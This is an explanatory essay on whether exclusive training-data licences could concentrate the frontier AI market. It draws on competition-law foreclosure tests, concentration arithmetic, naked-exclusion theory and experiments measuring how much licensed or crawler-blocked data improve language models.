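# Could exclusive training data licensing concentrate the frontier AI market?

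## What a training data licence is and what foreclosure means

A training data licence is a contract in which the owner of material such as a newspaper archive, a photo library or a forum's posts lets an AI developer train models on it. Developers took much of their early training data from the public web, and as that supply runs short, they have begun to pay owners for more. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) documents such deals from 2020 to 2025, the larger of which were worth tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

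Most of these contracts let the owner license the same material to others, but an exclusive contract forbids it. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, might license enough material exclusively to leave its competitors with worse models or no reason to stay in the business. Competition lawyers call this foreclosure, which means denying rivals an input or customers they need, so that they compete less well or leave the market.

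Stucke and Ezrachi's *Antitrust & AI supply chains* places data owners and gatherers at the top of a supply chain, alongside chip makers and cloud companies, with model developers below them and applications last. In competition law, data owners are "upstream" of developers, and the worry is that exclusive licences could affect which companies can still compete downstream.

### How developers use data

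Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. A language model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous, general collection of text, and each error leads to a slight adjustment of the numbers inside the model (its weights). Breadth matters most at this stage, so developers mix public web crawls with books, code, news archives and forum posts. Any one owner's material is therefore just part of a very large collection.

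Post-training follows and shapes what the model can do and how it behaves. It uses less data, often made to order: answers written by specialists, people's rankings of competing answers, and RL environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and automatic grading. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe an arrangement in which a platform such as Mercor finds the experts, and the developer pays their hourly rate plus a charge for coordination and quality control. A developer that commissions data this way can have exclusive use of it from the start.

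Retrieval differs from training because it doesn't change the model's weights. When a user asks about this morning's election result, the software searches a store of recent articles and adds the relevant passages to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer. A retrieval licence permits looking up and showing current content in this way, and a contract can grant it without granting any right to train.

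The two rights also end differently. A developer that loses a retrieval licence must stop showing the articles, but one whose training licence expires keeps the model that learned from them unless the contract requires it to retire the model. Exclusive training rights matter more for the frontier because they affect how capable models are. Exclusive retrieval rights could make one chatbot the only one to answer from a particular newspaper, but competitors' underlying models would remain as capable as before.

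### Permission and access

Data owners often sell two separate things in one contract, permission under copyright and access to the data. By giving permission, the owner agrees not to sue over the copying that training involves. To give access, the owner delivers the files or opens an interface (an API) through which the developer's computers can fetch them.

Suppose a newspaper has every article since 1995 on an open website and sells one developer exclusive permission to train on them. Rivals can still collect the pages, but in the United States their right to train on them depends on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. If fair use covers training, rivals don't need a licence, and the buyer has paid for something they can do for free. If it doesn't, the exclusive deal prevents any rival within reach of US courts from lawfully training on the articles.

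Suppose the newspaper also has forty years of unpublished reporters' notes on its own servers. Copyright law gives rival developers no right to demand a copy, and even a perfect fair use defence doesn't let a developer train on notes it can't obtain. Giving one developer exclusive access can therefore exclude all the others.

If a forum's members keep the copyright in their posts, the forum can't sell exclusive permission to use them. It can still sell access, because it controls the database and can block other companies' crawlers and charge for a feed. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, treats this control over flows of data as a source of market power separate from possessing the data. She says companies exercise it through terms of service, licences, exclusivity arrangements and APIs. Her examples include X, which restricted the use of its posts for AI training and limited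 its API.

Exclusivity is rarely complete. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call data only partially excludable because it is easy to copy, and a rival that crawled a site before it restricted access still has the data it collected. Exclusive access to an archive that five developers already hold therefore excludes very little, at least until a newcomer arrives without a copy. Exclusive access to a live feed is stronger because rivals don't already have copies of future posts.

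Some developers can keep data from others without a licence because they own the platform it comes from. Radsch reports that Google, which owns YouTube, has told other companies that training on YouTube videos breaches the site's terms. She compares Microsoft's use of GitHub, the code repository it owns, to a proprietary data licence with foreclosure effects for rival developers. A ban on exclusive licences would not affect either arrangement.

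### Exclusive, preferential and non-exclusive licences

The clauses below are invented, for a publisher licensing its archive and daily articles to one developer.

| Type of licence | Invented clause | Position of a rival developer |
|---|---|---|
| Non-exclusive | "The Publisher may grant the same rights to any other person on any terms." | Can buy the same material if the publisher will sell |
| Preferential | "The Publisher shall deliver new articles to the Developer thirty days before delivering them to any other AI developer." | Can buy, but later, at a higher price or in a thinner version |
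| Exclusive | "For three years the Publisher shall not supply the Archive to any other person for training AI models." | Cannot buy for that use until the three years end |

The exclusive clause covers only training, so the publisher could still sell retrieval rights to every chatbot developer, and it lapses after three years. It is therefore hard to judge a reported "exclusive" deal without knowing which uses it covers and how long it lasts. The value of a preferential term also depends on the use. A thirty-day head start matters a great deal for a product that answers questions about the news, but very little for a pretraining run over decades of text.

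Data are non-rival, meaning that many developers can use the same archive at once without using it up. Unlike a barrel of oil, an archive sold to one developer can still be sold to others unless the seller agrees to withhold it. A seller that agrees to this gives up every other sale it could have made, so the buyer has to pay for exclusivity. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas find that buyers do pay a premium for it.

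### Input foreclosure and the three-part test

Input foreclosure means cutting rivals off from something they need to make their product, which here is training data. The *Merger assessment guidelines* from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) describe total foreclosure as refusing to supply rivals, and partial foreclosure as supplying them at a higher price or worse quality. Partial foreclosure often works by raising rivals' costs, which benefits a company even at some expense to itself. The CMA's list of possible methods includes restricting intellectual property licences, shutting down APIs and limiting access to data, so it covers both permission and access.

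To establish foreclosure, the CMA must find that the company could harm its rivals by controlling the input, that doing so would be profitable, and that the harm to those rivals would substantially lessen competition overall. The European Commission's April 2026 draft merger guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE sulle concentrazioni fra imprese* (2026), set out the same test. The Commission adopted the final guidelines in December, as The Brussels Times reported in *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026).

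Both documents concern mergers, in which one company comes to own both the input and a business that uses it. An exclusive licence joins two companies by contract only, so the test needs some adapting. (Foreclosure is also a concern outside mergers, where EU law on dominant companies covers exclusive dealing and refusal to supply.)

The ability to foreclose rivals depends on how good the alternatives are and how much the input matters. An exclusive licence from a publisher with a dozen close substitutes gives the buyer little power over rivals. The CMA considers the input's effect on the quality of rivals' products and the pace of their innovation, as well as its share of their costs, so a cheap dataset could still count as important. Under the Commission's draft, it also matters whether rivals could respond in time, for instance by changing their production process to rely less on the input.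 AI developers might respond by commissioning new data or generating it with a model. The length of the contract matters too, because rivals can wait for a three-year licence to expire, whereas a merger can shut them out indefinitely.

A data owner has a financial incentive to grant an exclusive licence only if the buyer makes up for the lost sales to other developers. Suppose the owner of an archive licenses it to five developers for $10 million each, earning $50 million. If Developer A wants exclusive access for a year, the owner would lose $40 million in sales to the other four, so A would have to pay at least $40 million more than the price of a shared licence.

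The Commission's draft uses two measures that help estimate what A gains from exclusivity. The departure rate is the share of rivals' customers who leave because of the foreclosure, and the diversion ratio is the share of those customers who switch to the foreclosing company. Suppose the four rivals have combined annual sales of $20 billion, 40% of departing business goes to A, and half of each extra dollar of sales is profit. If lacking the archive reduces the rivals' sales by 1%, they lose $200 million. A gains $80 million of those sales and makes $40 million in profit, just enough to cover the cost of exclusivity. A would therefore do better to share the archive unless its rivals would lose more than 1% of their sales without it.

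At the same margin, the rivals stand to lose $100 million in profit between them, so they could outbid A by offering the owner more for shared licences. They might fail to do so if they bargain separately or notice too late. A might also be willing to pay more than this year's profits justify, because a loss now could weaken competitors' investment or keep a newcomer out later. The Commission's draft recognises such dynamic incentives, especially where data and scale reinforce each other. The calculation still depends on how much worse a model becomes without the archive and whether customers notice.

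Shutting out a competitor does not always harm competition. If A shuts out one small developer while several strong ones continue with their own data, customers may lose nothing. The CMA's guidelines allow for this where enough credible rivals remain unaffected. The harm is greater if the excluded company was an important competitor, or if exclusion stops new ones from entering. Where it stops entry, the harm to customers may take years to appear.

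### Measuring concentration

In a concentrated market, a few companies make most of the sales. The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is calculated by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero.

Five equal developers have 20% each, so the index is 5 × 20², or 2,000. If one leaves and its customers spread evenly over the rest, four developers have 25% each and the index is 4 × 25², or 2,500. Other outcomes are possible:

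| Outcome | Market shares (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Five equal developers | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 2,000 |
| One leaves, customers spread evenly | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 2,500 |
| One leaves, all its customers go to the exclusive licensee | 40, 20, 20, 20 | 2,800 |
| Nobody leaves, licensee takes two points from each rival | 28, 18, 18, 18, 18 | 2,080 |

*Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines shared by the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission classes a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points in such a market, though the companies can rebut the presumption. A market split equally among five developers would score 2,000, so it would be highly concentrated even before any of them left.

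No such presumption applies to a licence, but the thresholds give a sense of scale. When one of five developers exits, the index rises by 500 points or more. In the last row of the table, the licensee has grown by 40%, but the index has risen by only 80 points. Partial foreclosure can therefore shift a lot of business with little effect on the index. Calculating the index also requires reliable market shares, and where these are hard to obtain, the US agencies may count the significant competitors instead.

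### Three views of exclusive licensing

One view is that exclusive licences would shut out rivals, because access to valuable data is increasingly restricted and whoever buys sole access can deny it to everyone else. Another is that rivals can do without the licensed data, because many data sources have substitutes, as Abbott and Marar argue in work that Radsch cites. A third is that paying for licences favours large developers whether or not the licences are exclusive, because a rich company can afford fees that may keep a smaller one out of the market.

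## The case that exclusive licences would shut out rivals

Kristelia García and Christian Peukert warned in a symposium in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that data licensing could close the AI market to newcomers. Radsch shares the worry but considers exclusive contracts themselves less important. All three expect an early advantage in data to grow, because the developer that has it attracts more customers and can then afford more data.

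### How one licence could pay for the next

García's argument starts from the scarcity of human-written text. The web is filling up with AI-generated text, and she cites researchers' warnings of "model collapse", in which models trained mostly on other models' output become less and less accurate. Text that people wrote before about 2022, when generative AI came into wide use, doesn't have this problem, and its supply is fixed. On her account, this makes old archives much more valuable, just as their owners have begun to sell access to them.

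Her main example is OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, reportedly worth $250 million over five years. A startup can't match a nine-figure price, and it has no cutting-edge AI tools to offer the owner as part of the payment. García calls the resulting barrier a "data moat". The full argument then goes in a circle:

1. A leading developer buys sole access to human-made material that rivals can't replace.
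2. Rivals train on what is left, and their models do worse wherever that material matters.
3. Some of their customers move to the leader, which gains revenue and more records of how people use its models.
4. The leader improves its next model with those records and bids more for the next dataset.

The last step can hold even if the rival is able to borrow freely. Suppose an archive would raise any developer's sales by 1%. That is $200 million a year for a developer with sales of $20 billion, but only $50 million for one with sales of $5 billion, so the larger developer will outbid the smaller. However, this assumes that both gain the same percentage. If the smaller developer has a worse model and would gain 5% from the archive, it would add $250 million in sales and could outbid the leader.

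Losing even a small share of its customers could seriously harm a frontier developer. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) explain that training a model costs a great deal while serving one more customer costs very little, so the developer with the most customers has the lowest average cost. They conclude that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company could supply the whole market more cheaply than several. They think scarce inputs, including data, add to this tendency. A hypothetical rival that spends $10 billion a year on training, and keeps half of each dollar of sales to cover it, would make a small profit on sales of $21 billion. If it lost 5% of those sales, it would make a small loss. Investors might cover such losses for years, but only if they saw a reason to. Vipra and Korinek expected much fiercer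 competition among models behind the frontier, so the danger is mainly to companies trying to reach the frontier or stay there.

García's "digital enclosure loop" adds a content company to this circle. She imagines a streaming platform that makes its own films and shows them nowhere else. Subscribers come for the films, and the platform records what they watch. Its AI partner trains on the films and the viewing records, and the resulting model improves the platform's recommendations, subtitles and translations, or even makes new programmes. The better service attracts more subscribers, which gives the platform more records. Eventually, a few pairs of content companies and AI developers could dominate both markets.

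The loop is a forecast, though García cites Meta's $14 billion investment in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and xAI's purchase of Twitter as signs that it has begun. Neither is a licence, and merger law is the more obvious tool against such deals. Viewing records help most with recommending films, and it's less clear what they would add to a general-purpose model.

### Contracts that are exclusive in effect

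Peukert's argument covers more contracts, because he thinks a deal can be exclusive in effect without an exclusivity clause. Preferential terms, volume discounts or early access may leave rivals unable to get an essential dataset on comparable terms. For example, a scientific publisher might offer any developer its whole catalogue for $20 million or a single journal for $5 million. A small developer that can afford only two journals would pay half as much as a large developer that buys the whole catalogue, but would get only a tiny part of the material.

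He also argues that if creators see their work enriching AI companies without recognition or payment, some will put it behind paywalls or produce less of it. As the open web shrinks, developers without licences have to train on older, narrower and more repetitive material, and some leave the market. The remaining developers can charge users more, and with fewer buyers competing for data, they can also pay owners less. Peukert expects concentration among publishers too, because only the largest can negotiate with AI companies directly. Both he and García want the law to guarantee access through a statutory licence.

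Radsch reviewed the public information about these deals and found exclusivity between data owners and AI developers "extraordinarily rare". She concedes that licensed data are unlikely to be decisive if exclusivity stays that rare, but she worries about three forms of "functional exclusivity". A licence may require the developer to use the data on a particular company's cloud. The buyer may pay partly in AI credits, tools or wider distribution, which makes it costly for the owner to switch partners. Confidentiality terms keep owners from comparing offers or bargaining together.

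These practices exclude rivals to very different degrees. A publisher that has built its website around one developer's tools can still send its archive to another developer. A cloud condition is more restrictive, since a rival that trains elsewhere would have to move its work or go without the data. Secrecy doesn't keep data from rivals, but it weakens owners, which may make it harder for them to resist an exclusive offer.

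Google got exclusive access to Reddit's data for search, but not for AI development. Radsch reports that after its deal with Google, Reddit blocked other search engines' crawlers, so only Google's search engine had access to the site. She also reports that Reddit sold data access to both Google and OpenAI, for $60 million each. García lists OpenAI's Reddit licence among her exclusive deals, but it wasn't exclusive among AI developers, since Google and its main AI competitor were both buying the same posts.

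Radsch's broader idea, "layered data power", is that different kinds of data reinforce each other. A large technology company has records from its own products, licensed material, pages collected from the web, and synthetic data from its own models. She says licensed data amplify the rest. In her view, synthetic data don't remove a newcomer's disadvantage, because their quality depends on the model that generates them, and so on the real data used to train it. She also argues that licences let incumbents present themselves as responsible after they have already collected vast amounts of unlicensed material.

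If she is right, an archive is worth more to Google than to a startup, and Google will usually win an auction for it. But the same reasoning makes any single licence less important, since Google would still have the rest of its data if it lost the auction.

### How fast data lose their value

Peukert says that AI models need a continuous flow of new material, and he supports this with an experiment on news recommendations. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) reports the experiment, which ran on a German news site with more than 20 million visitors a month. For over 20 weeks from December 2017, either the human editor or an algorithm, chosen at random on each visit, picked the fourth article on the homepage. The algorithm did worse than the editor with readers it had little data on. Once it had data from about 50 of a reader's visits, its picks got 18.5% more clicks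 than the editor's, and further visits added little.

A programming mistake then created a second experiment. Someone had written the year 2017 into the code, so for the first six days of January 2018 the algorithm received no new data on what each reader clicked. Clicks on its picks fell to 11% below clicks on the editor's. The drop was smaller for readers with a long history on the site. Peukert writes in his ProMarket essay that without fresh personal data, the recommendations' effectiveness fell to zero after a day and a half.

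If the flow of new data matters more than the stock, the case for foreclosure is stronger where one developer controls a live feed. But barriers to entry are also lower, as Claussen and colleagues recognise, because a newcomer doesn't need to reproduce everything the incumbent has collected over the years. A larger audience improved the early recommendations only for readers whose tastes were close to the average, which limits the advantage of size. Sen said in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New research examines algorithms vs editors* that data could give a news organisation some strategic advantage, but not the kind that leads to dominance.

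García thinks archives are valuable because they are old, while Peukert thinks data lose value as they age, but both can be right about different uses. The experiment measured how well click histories predicted the next click, and a reader's interests can change overnight. A language model that learned chemistry or French from articles published in 2015 does not lose that knowledge in 36 hours. The closest equivalent to the German site is a chatbot that answers questions about today's news, for which the valuable right is retrieval. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about how long an exclusive licence for pretraining data would hurt rivals.

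### When an owner gains by selling to one buyer

The News Corp price is a poor guide to what an owner would charge for an exclusive licence, because what a developer will pay depends on who else gets the data. The example below uses invented annual profits, in millions of dollars.

| | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of a sole holder | 90 | 50 |
| Profit of each developer without the data when one rival holds them | 30 | 15 |
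| Profit of each developer when all hold the data | 50 | 20 |
| Profit of a developer that alone lacks the data | 30 | 12 |
| Highest price of an exclusive licence | 90 − 30 = **60** | 50 − 15 = **35** |
| Highest income from licensing everyone | 2 × (50 − 30) = **40** | 5 × (20 − 12) = **40** |

If two developers compete for an exclusive licence, the winner earns 90 and the loser earns 30, so each will bid up to 60. If the owner plans to license both, each developer earns 50 if it accepts and 30 if it declines, so each will pay at most 20. The owner therefore prefers the exclusive sale, which can bring in up to 60, compared with at most 40 from licensing both.

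With five developers, an exclusive licence sells for at most 35, while five ordinary licences at 8 each bring the owner 40. Exclusivity tends to be most profitable when there are few buyers, because each additional developer can add a fee under ordinary licensing, while an exclusive sale brings in only one. Exclusive sales are more likely for RL environments than for newspaper archives, because few companies train models that could use the environments, and developers pay a premium for exclusive access to them.

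The five-developer result depends on how much a developer earns when it alone lacks the data. Here it earns 12, compared with 15 when three others also lack it. If it still earned 15, each licence would sell for only 5, all five would bring in 25, and the owner would go back to selling exclusively for 35. The owner's decision also takes no account of customers. Ordinary licensing happens to keep more developers competing, but it doesn't even maximise the industry's profits, since the five developers earn 110 in total under exclusivity and 100 when all hold the data.

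Exclusion can also make later exclusion more likely. If three of the five developers left the market, the next data owner would have only two potential buyers, and its situation might match the first column of the table. The early exclusive deals are the hardest to explain this way, because owners would sign them while several other buyers were still willing to pay.

Formal models of information sales support part of this. *Selling Information in Competitive Environments* (2022) models a seller who knows which action is right and offers that knowledge to competing buyers. Informing just one buyer is worth more when each buyer's success does more harm to the others. If there is no such harm, the seller would inform every buyer worth selling to. In one worked case, though, fiercer competition made buyers pay more and keep less without giving any of them exclusive information. A data owner can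 thus profit from rivalry between developers while still selling to several of them.

*Selling Data to a Competitor* (2023) deals with a seller that also competes with the buyer, as Google does when another developer wants YouTube videos. It uses a Hotelling model, in which customers are spread along a line between two companies and lean towards the nearer one. The data show where customers are on that line. Selling some of these data to a rival can raise both companies' profits, so a developer that owns valuable data won't always want to keep all of them. Both models concern information that guides a company's decisions about a market, and neither was built for training data, which change the quality of the product itself.

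### Naked exclusion

The calculation so far covers only one data owner. A developer trying to keep out newcomers would have to deal with many, which could make exclusion cheaper. This theory comes from *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991), where "naked" describes a contract whose only purpose is to exclude a rival.

They were answering a well-known objection from economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago. If a monopolist asked customers to promise never to buy from a competitor, they would want compensation for losing the lower prices that competition brings. The monopolist couldn't afford to compensate them all, because monopoly prices cost customers more than the monopolist gains. On this view, exclusive contracts that survive in the market must have some other, more useful purpose.

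Customers may not need compensation to sign an exclusive contract. Suppose there are 100 customers and a new competitor needs 15 of them to cover its costs. If 86 sign with the monopolist, only 14 remain, and the competitor stays away. A customer who expects 86 others to sign gains nothing by refusing, because no competitor is coming either way. That customer will sign for almost nothing, and so will everyone else who expects the same, even though they would all be better off if they all refused.

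Exclusion can work even when customers decide in turn and can see what the others did. In another of Rasmusen and colleagues' examples, the monopolist earns 10 from each of 100 customers, each customer loses 14 if exclusion succeeds, and the monopolist needs 90 signatures. Fully compensating 90 customers would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 in profit. Once 70 have signed, however, the monopolist needs only 20 of the remaining 30. Compensating those 20 would cost 280 and secure 300 in profit, so the monopolist would certainly pay them if it had to. The remaining customers can see this and have no reason to refuse, so they sign for nothing. Even the first 70 have little bargaining power once it is clear that exclusion will succeed.

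*Robust Exclusion Through Loyalty Discounts* identifies the common feature of such models as an externality, in which part of the loss from signing falls on people outside the contract. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston later revised the analysis, and Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley restated its limits in their reply, *Naked Exclusion* (2000). They wrote that exclusion works only if companies need some minimum scale to operate, and if the victims, who may be customers or suppliers, expect it to succeed and can't coordinate against it. They added that the theory doesn't fit the facts of the three leading US Supreme Court cases on exclusive dealing and still needs empirical testing.

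In data licensing, the dominant company is the buyer, and the data owners promise exclusivity. Suppose there are 20 comparable archives and a newcomer needs any six to train a competitive model. To shut the newcomer out, the leading developer must sign 15 owners, leaving five archives for sale. An owner that expects 15 others to sign doesn't think it is giving up a second customer, so it may accept a small payment. Later, when the licences come up for renewal, all 20 owners face a single strong buyer and get less for their archives. The users of AI models, who take no part in the negotiations, also lose.

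The argument now depends on the minimum amount of data a newcomer needs, rather than the minimum number of customers. If public, commissioned or synthetic data can replace the archives, the newcomer needs none of them and the contracts exclude nobody. If it needs just one archive, any owner can let it enter by refusing to sign with the leader, so the leader must again pay every owner in full. Owners also give up more by signing than customers do in the original model, because an archive can earn fees from both companies, while a customer buys a given product from only one.

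The larger difference is that the competitor in the 1991 model arrives after the contracts are signed, whereas other frontier developers already exist and have the money to make their own offers. DeGraba (2008), in *Naked Exclusion by an Input Supplier*, noted that the earlier models work only when exclusion is complete and the newcomer can't offer exclusive contracts itself. Naked exclusion therefore better explains how today's leaders might keep out a company that doesn't exist yet than how one of them might defeat the others.

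The leading buyer must also matter enough to data owners that they would give up all other buyers. In *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, Alex Slawson argued that an AI company could demand exclusive supply of computing power only if it had monopsony power, meaning power over sellers as a dominant buyer. Slawson thought the risk was not yet significant, because most AI companies bought too little computing power or belonged to corporate groups that supplied their own. Publishers can't use their archives to build a rival chatbot as easily as a cloud company can use its chips, but they too can refuse a buyer when others are waiting.

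Whether owners can coordinate depends partly on institutions. *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009) reports a laboratory test of the theory. When the seller had to offer everyone the same terms, letting buyers communicate made exclusion less likely and offers more generous. When buyers could communicate but the seller could offer them different terms, exclusion became more likely. AI licences are usually private deals with individual terms, and the confidentiality clauses that Radsch describes make it harder for owners to compare them. However, Peukert lists collective bodies that have begun to license their members' works for AI use, including the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States and VG WORT in Germany. If owners all sell through the same body, a developer can't play them off against each other.

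A single owner can sometimes profit from excluding a rival, even without any failure to coordinate. Kitamura, Matsushima and Sato (2015) modelled one supplier, one established buyer and one newcomer that turns the input into products more efficiently. The newcomer may need so little of the input that its entry would reduce the supplier's earnings, so the established buyer can pay the supplier not to sell to it. Something similar could happen with training tasks sold by the piece. If a startup needed a tenth as many tasks to reach the same performance, the seller would lose little by turning it away. The argument doesn't apply to an archive sold whole for a flat fee.

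### What would have to be true of the market

Exclusive licences could shut out frontier rivals only if the contracts kept training material from them, either by forbidding other sales or through terms with nearly the same effect. A long list of large deals isn't enough to show that the contracts do this.

The contracts would also have to cover most of the good substitutes, and models trained without the material would have to be worse at tasks customers pay for. The most direct test is to train two otherwise identical models, one with the material and one without, and compare them on those tasks. If a developer without the licence could close the gap by commissioning a few thousand expert answers, exclusivity would do little to keep rivals out.

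Owners would need a reason to turn other buyers away. They could plausibly have one where only two or three developers are possible customers, or where there are many owners and each believes the newcomer will fail whatever that owner does. A publisher with five well-funded developers asking for the same archive seems less likely to have one.

To keep shutting out rivals, the leader would have to keep renewing its exclusive licences or build an advantage that outlasts them. By the time a licence ends, rivals may have run out of money, or the leader may have used its extra customers and revenue to get so far ahead that the licensed data no longer helps rivals catch up.

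## The case that rivals can do without the licensed data

Exclusive licences can't shut out rivals that have other data to train on. Several American scholars of law and economics think rivals usually do, and they expect developers to compete mainly on engineering and computing power. Abbott and Marar make the fullest case in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* Both work at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University.

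People who think rivals can do without the licensed data point out that data are non-rival: one developer's use doesn't prevent another's, so an owner usually has a financial reason to sell to both large and small developers. Developers can also crawl the web, download open collections or buy from data brokers, so they can usually carry on without any one archive. Past a certain point, more data of the same kind improve a model very little, while the cost of cleaning them keeps rising. A face recognition system trained on a million representative faces gains little from extra ones, and a competitor with a better algorithm can still overtake it.

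Abbott and Marar also treat the price of data as an ordinary business cost. They count a cost as a barrier to entry only if it hinders entry in a way that leaves consumers worse off than the regulation meant to fix it would. A startup that can't afford an archive hasn't necessarily met a barrier, because investors will fund a startup with good prospects. This reasoning doesn't apply well to exclusive licences, because even a well-funded startup can't buy data that the owner has promised not to sell to others.

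The industry's history gives this argument some support. Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, told Japan's competition authority that the largest technology companies had far more data than OpenAI or the image generator Midjourney, yet had largely failed to outcompete them. Abbott and Marar report that 17 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4 by November 2024, although it had led the field comfortably a year earlier. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, notes that Nokia and BlackBerry quickly lost the phone market. He also finds that AI developers typically work with several large technology platforms on non-exclusive terms, which makes foreclosure less likely.

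These examples show that owning a lot of data doesn't guarantee success. They are weaker evidence about a developer that lacks data its competitors have, because OpenAI could crawl the same public web as Google. The non-exclusive relationships Barnett describes mostly supply money and computing power, so they don't resolve the question of data licences. He also wants courts or legislators to strengthen copyright in AI training, which would remove the cheapest substitute for a licence, unlicensed copying from the web.

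Abbott and Marar's strongest argument is that having the right data matters more than having a lot. They say 100,000 varied faces are better for training than a million faces of one sex or race. A newcomer may therefore need only a small, well-chosen collection. But this argument may also help their opponents, because if another developer has sole rights to that collection, the newcomer is worse off than it would be if volume were enough.

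### Removing websites that block AI crawlers

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained models with and without text from websites that use a file called robots.txt to refuse AI crawlers. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and removed every site that blocked any of about a dozen crawlers in January 2025. They removed a site's old pages even if it had allowed crawling in the past. This cut the collection by 8%.

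One model trained on the full collection, another on a version without the blocked sites, and a third on a version that also left out 1,158 news publishers, or roughly another 4% of the text. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Across ten standard tests, the model trained on all the text averaged 42.5%, the one without the blocked sites 42.8%, and the one also without the news publishers 42.6%.

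Fan and colleagues think republication explains much of this. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a 50-word passage with The New York Times. After the researchers removed the blocked sites, including the newspaper's own, 0.267% still did, often because other websites had reprinted the articles. An exclusive licence from a newspaper would not remove those copies either.

However, the tests could have missed a real difference. All three models scored between 20% and 21% on CommonsenseQA, where random guessing gives 20%. The model trained without blocked sites had a higher average only because of Winogrande, a two-choice test on which it scored 57.5% against 52.2%. Without Winogrande, the model trained on all the text would lead by 0.3 points. Gaps this small are probably noise, whichever model leads.

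Medicine was the main exception. Fan and colleagues took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without pages from blocked medical sites such as WebMD. With those pages, it scored 63.0% instead of 61.4% on PubMedQA, a biomedical research test, and 46.9% instead of 44.5% on a set of public health and science questions. Adding blocked news or mathematics sites made no consistent difference. A rival could get some of the medical text elsewhere, since one of the blocked sites, BioMed Central, publishes open-access papers that are also in public repositories.

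Blocking crawlers is more common among large sites and reputable news sites. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites an audit of three training collections that found restrictions on 26.5% of the 2,000 sites supplying the most text, but on only 3.4% of a random sample. It also cites a finding that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer that relied on the remaining pages would get less text and perhaps less accurate text. The developers of Apertus, an open multilingual model, also removed blocked sites retroactively, and *Apertus* (2025) reports that they lost more text in English than in other languages. Fan and colleagues warn that the gap could widen if more owners opt out.

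### Books and newspapers in Norwegian

Anyone could read most of the pages in that experiment, so it tested the loss of permission more than the loss of access. A Norwegian experiment used material closer to what a publisher might license exclusively. Norway's government wanted evidence to help it set payments to authors, so it turned to the National Library, which has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers ever published in the country. Rights holders agreed to let researchers train models on this material.

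For *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues built a base collection of 40 billion words from web pages, code, government reports and out-of-copyright works. An extended collection of 82 billion words added publishers' books and newspapers, along with more foreign text to keep the languages in proportion. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each, using about 256 billion tokens, and compared the two on 28 tasks in Norwegian. The model trained with the publishers' material did 6.73% better on average.

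The researchers then gave the base model further training on different parts of the protected material:

| Text added to the base model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction | −1.40% |

Newspapers alone produced nearly all of the benefit, which is the best experimental evidence that losing the archives of one type of publisher could hurt a developer. The figures in the table probably overstate the effect, because each of these models had 10,000 more training steps than the base model, and no comparison model was trained for those extra steps on more of the base text. The extended model had no extra steps, but its collection also contained more foreign text.

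The advantage almost disappeared when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, instead of from scratch. They suggest that either Mistral 7B had already trained on so much text that additional material made little difference, or it had already learned from similar protected material. In the second case, the developer would still benefit from publishers' work through someone else's model. Training on about 5,000 instructions written by research assistants also narrowed the gap.

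After seeing the results, some rights holders objected to the release of models trained partly on their newspapers. De la Rosa and colleagues removed those newspapers, about a billion words, from the base collection and trained replacement models, which performed about as well. Newspapers as a whole were valuable, but the models could do without this group. A developer hoping to weaken its rivals would therefore need exclusive licences from most of the publishers in a language, which are easier to get in Norwegian than in English.

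### Training only on openly licensed text

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, gathered eight terabytes of text, all of it in the public domain or under an open licence. It came from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, code and old books. They used it to train two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The one-trillion-token model outperformed models of the same size and training budget, such as Meta's Llama 1, on more than half of the tests. It was strong on academic knowledge and code but weaker on everyday situations, perhaps because the collection has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport.

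Those competitors dated from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a newer model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than both Comma models on most tests. Kandpal and colleagues consider this comparison unreliable because the training budgets differ, but it does reveal a limit of openly licensed text. They had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach even two trillion tokens.

A direct comparison was less favourable to openly licensed text. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on nine collections, using 300 billion tokens and the same method each time. At every model size, models trained on Comma or Common Corpus, both openly licensed, performed worse than models trained on any of the curated collections with mixed or unspecified licences.

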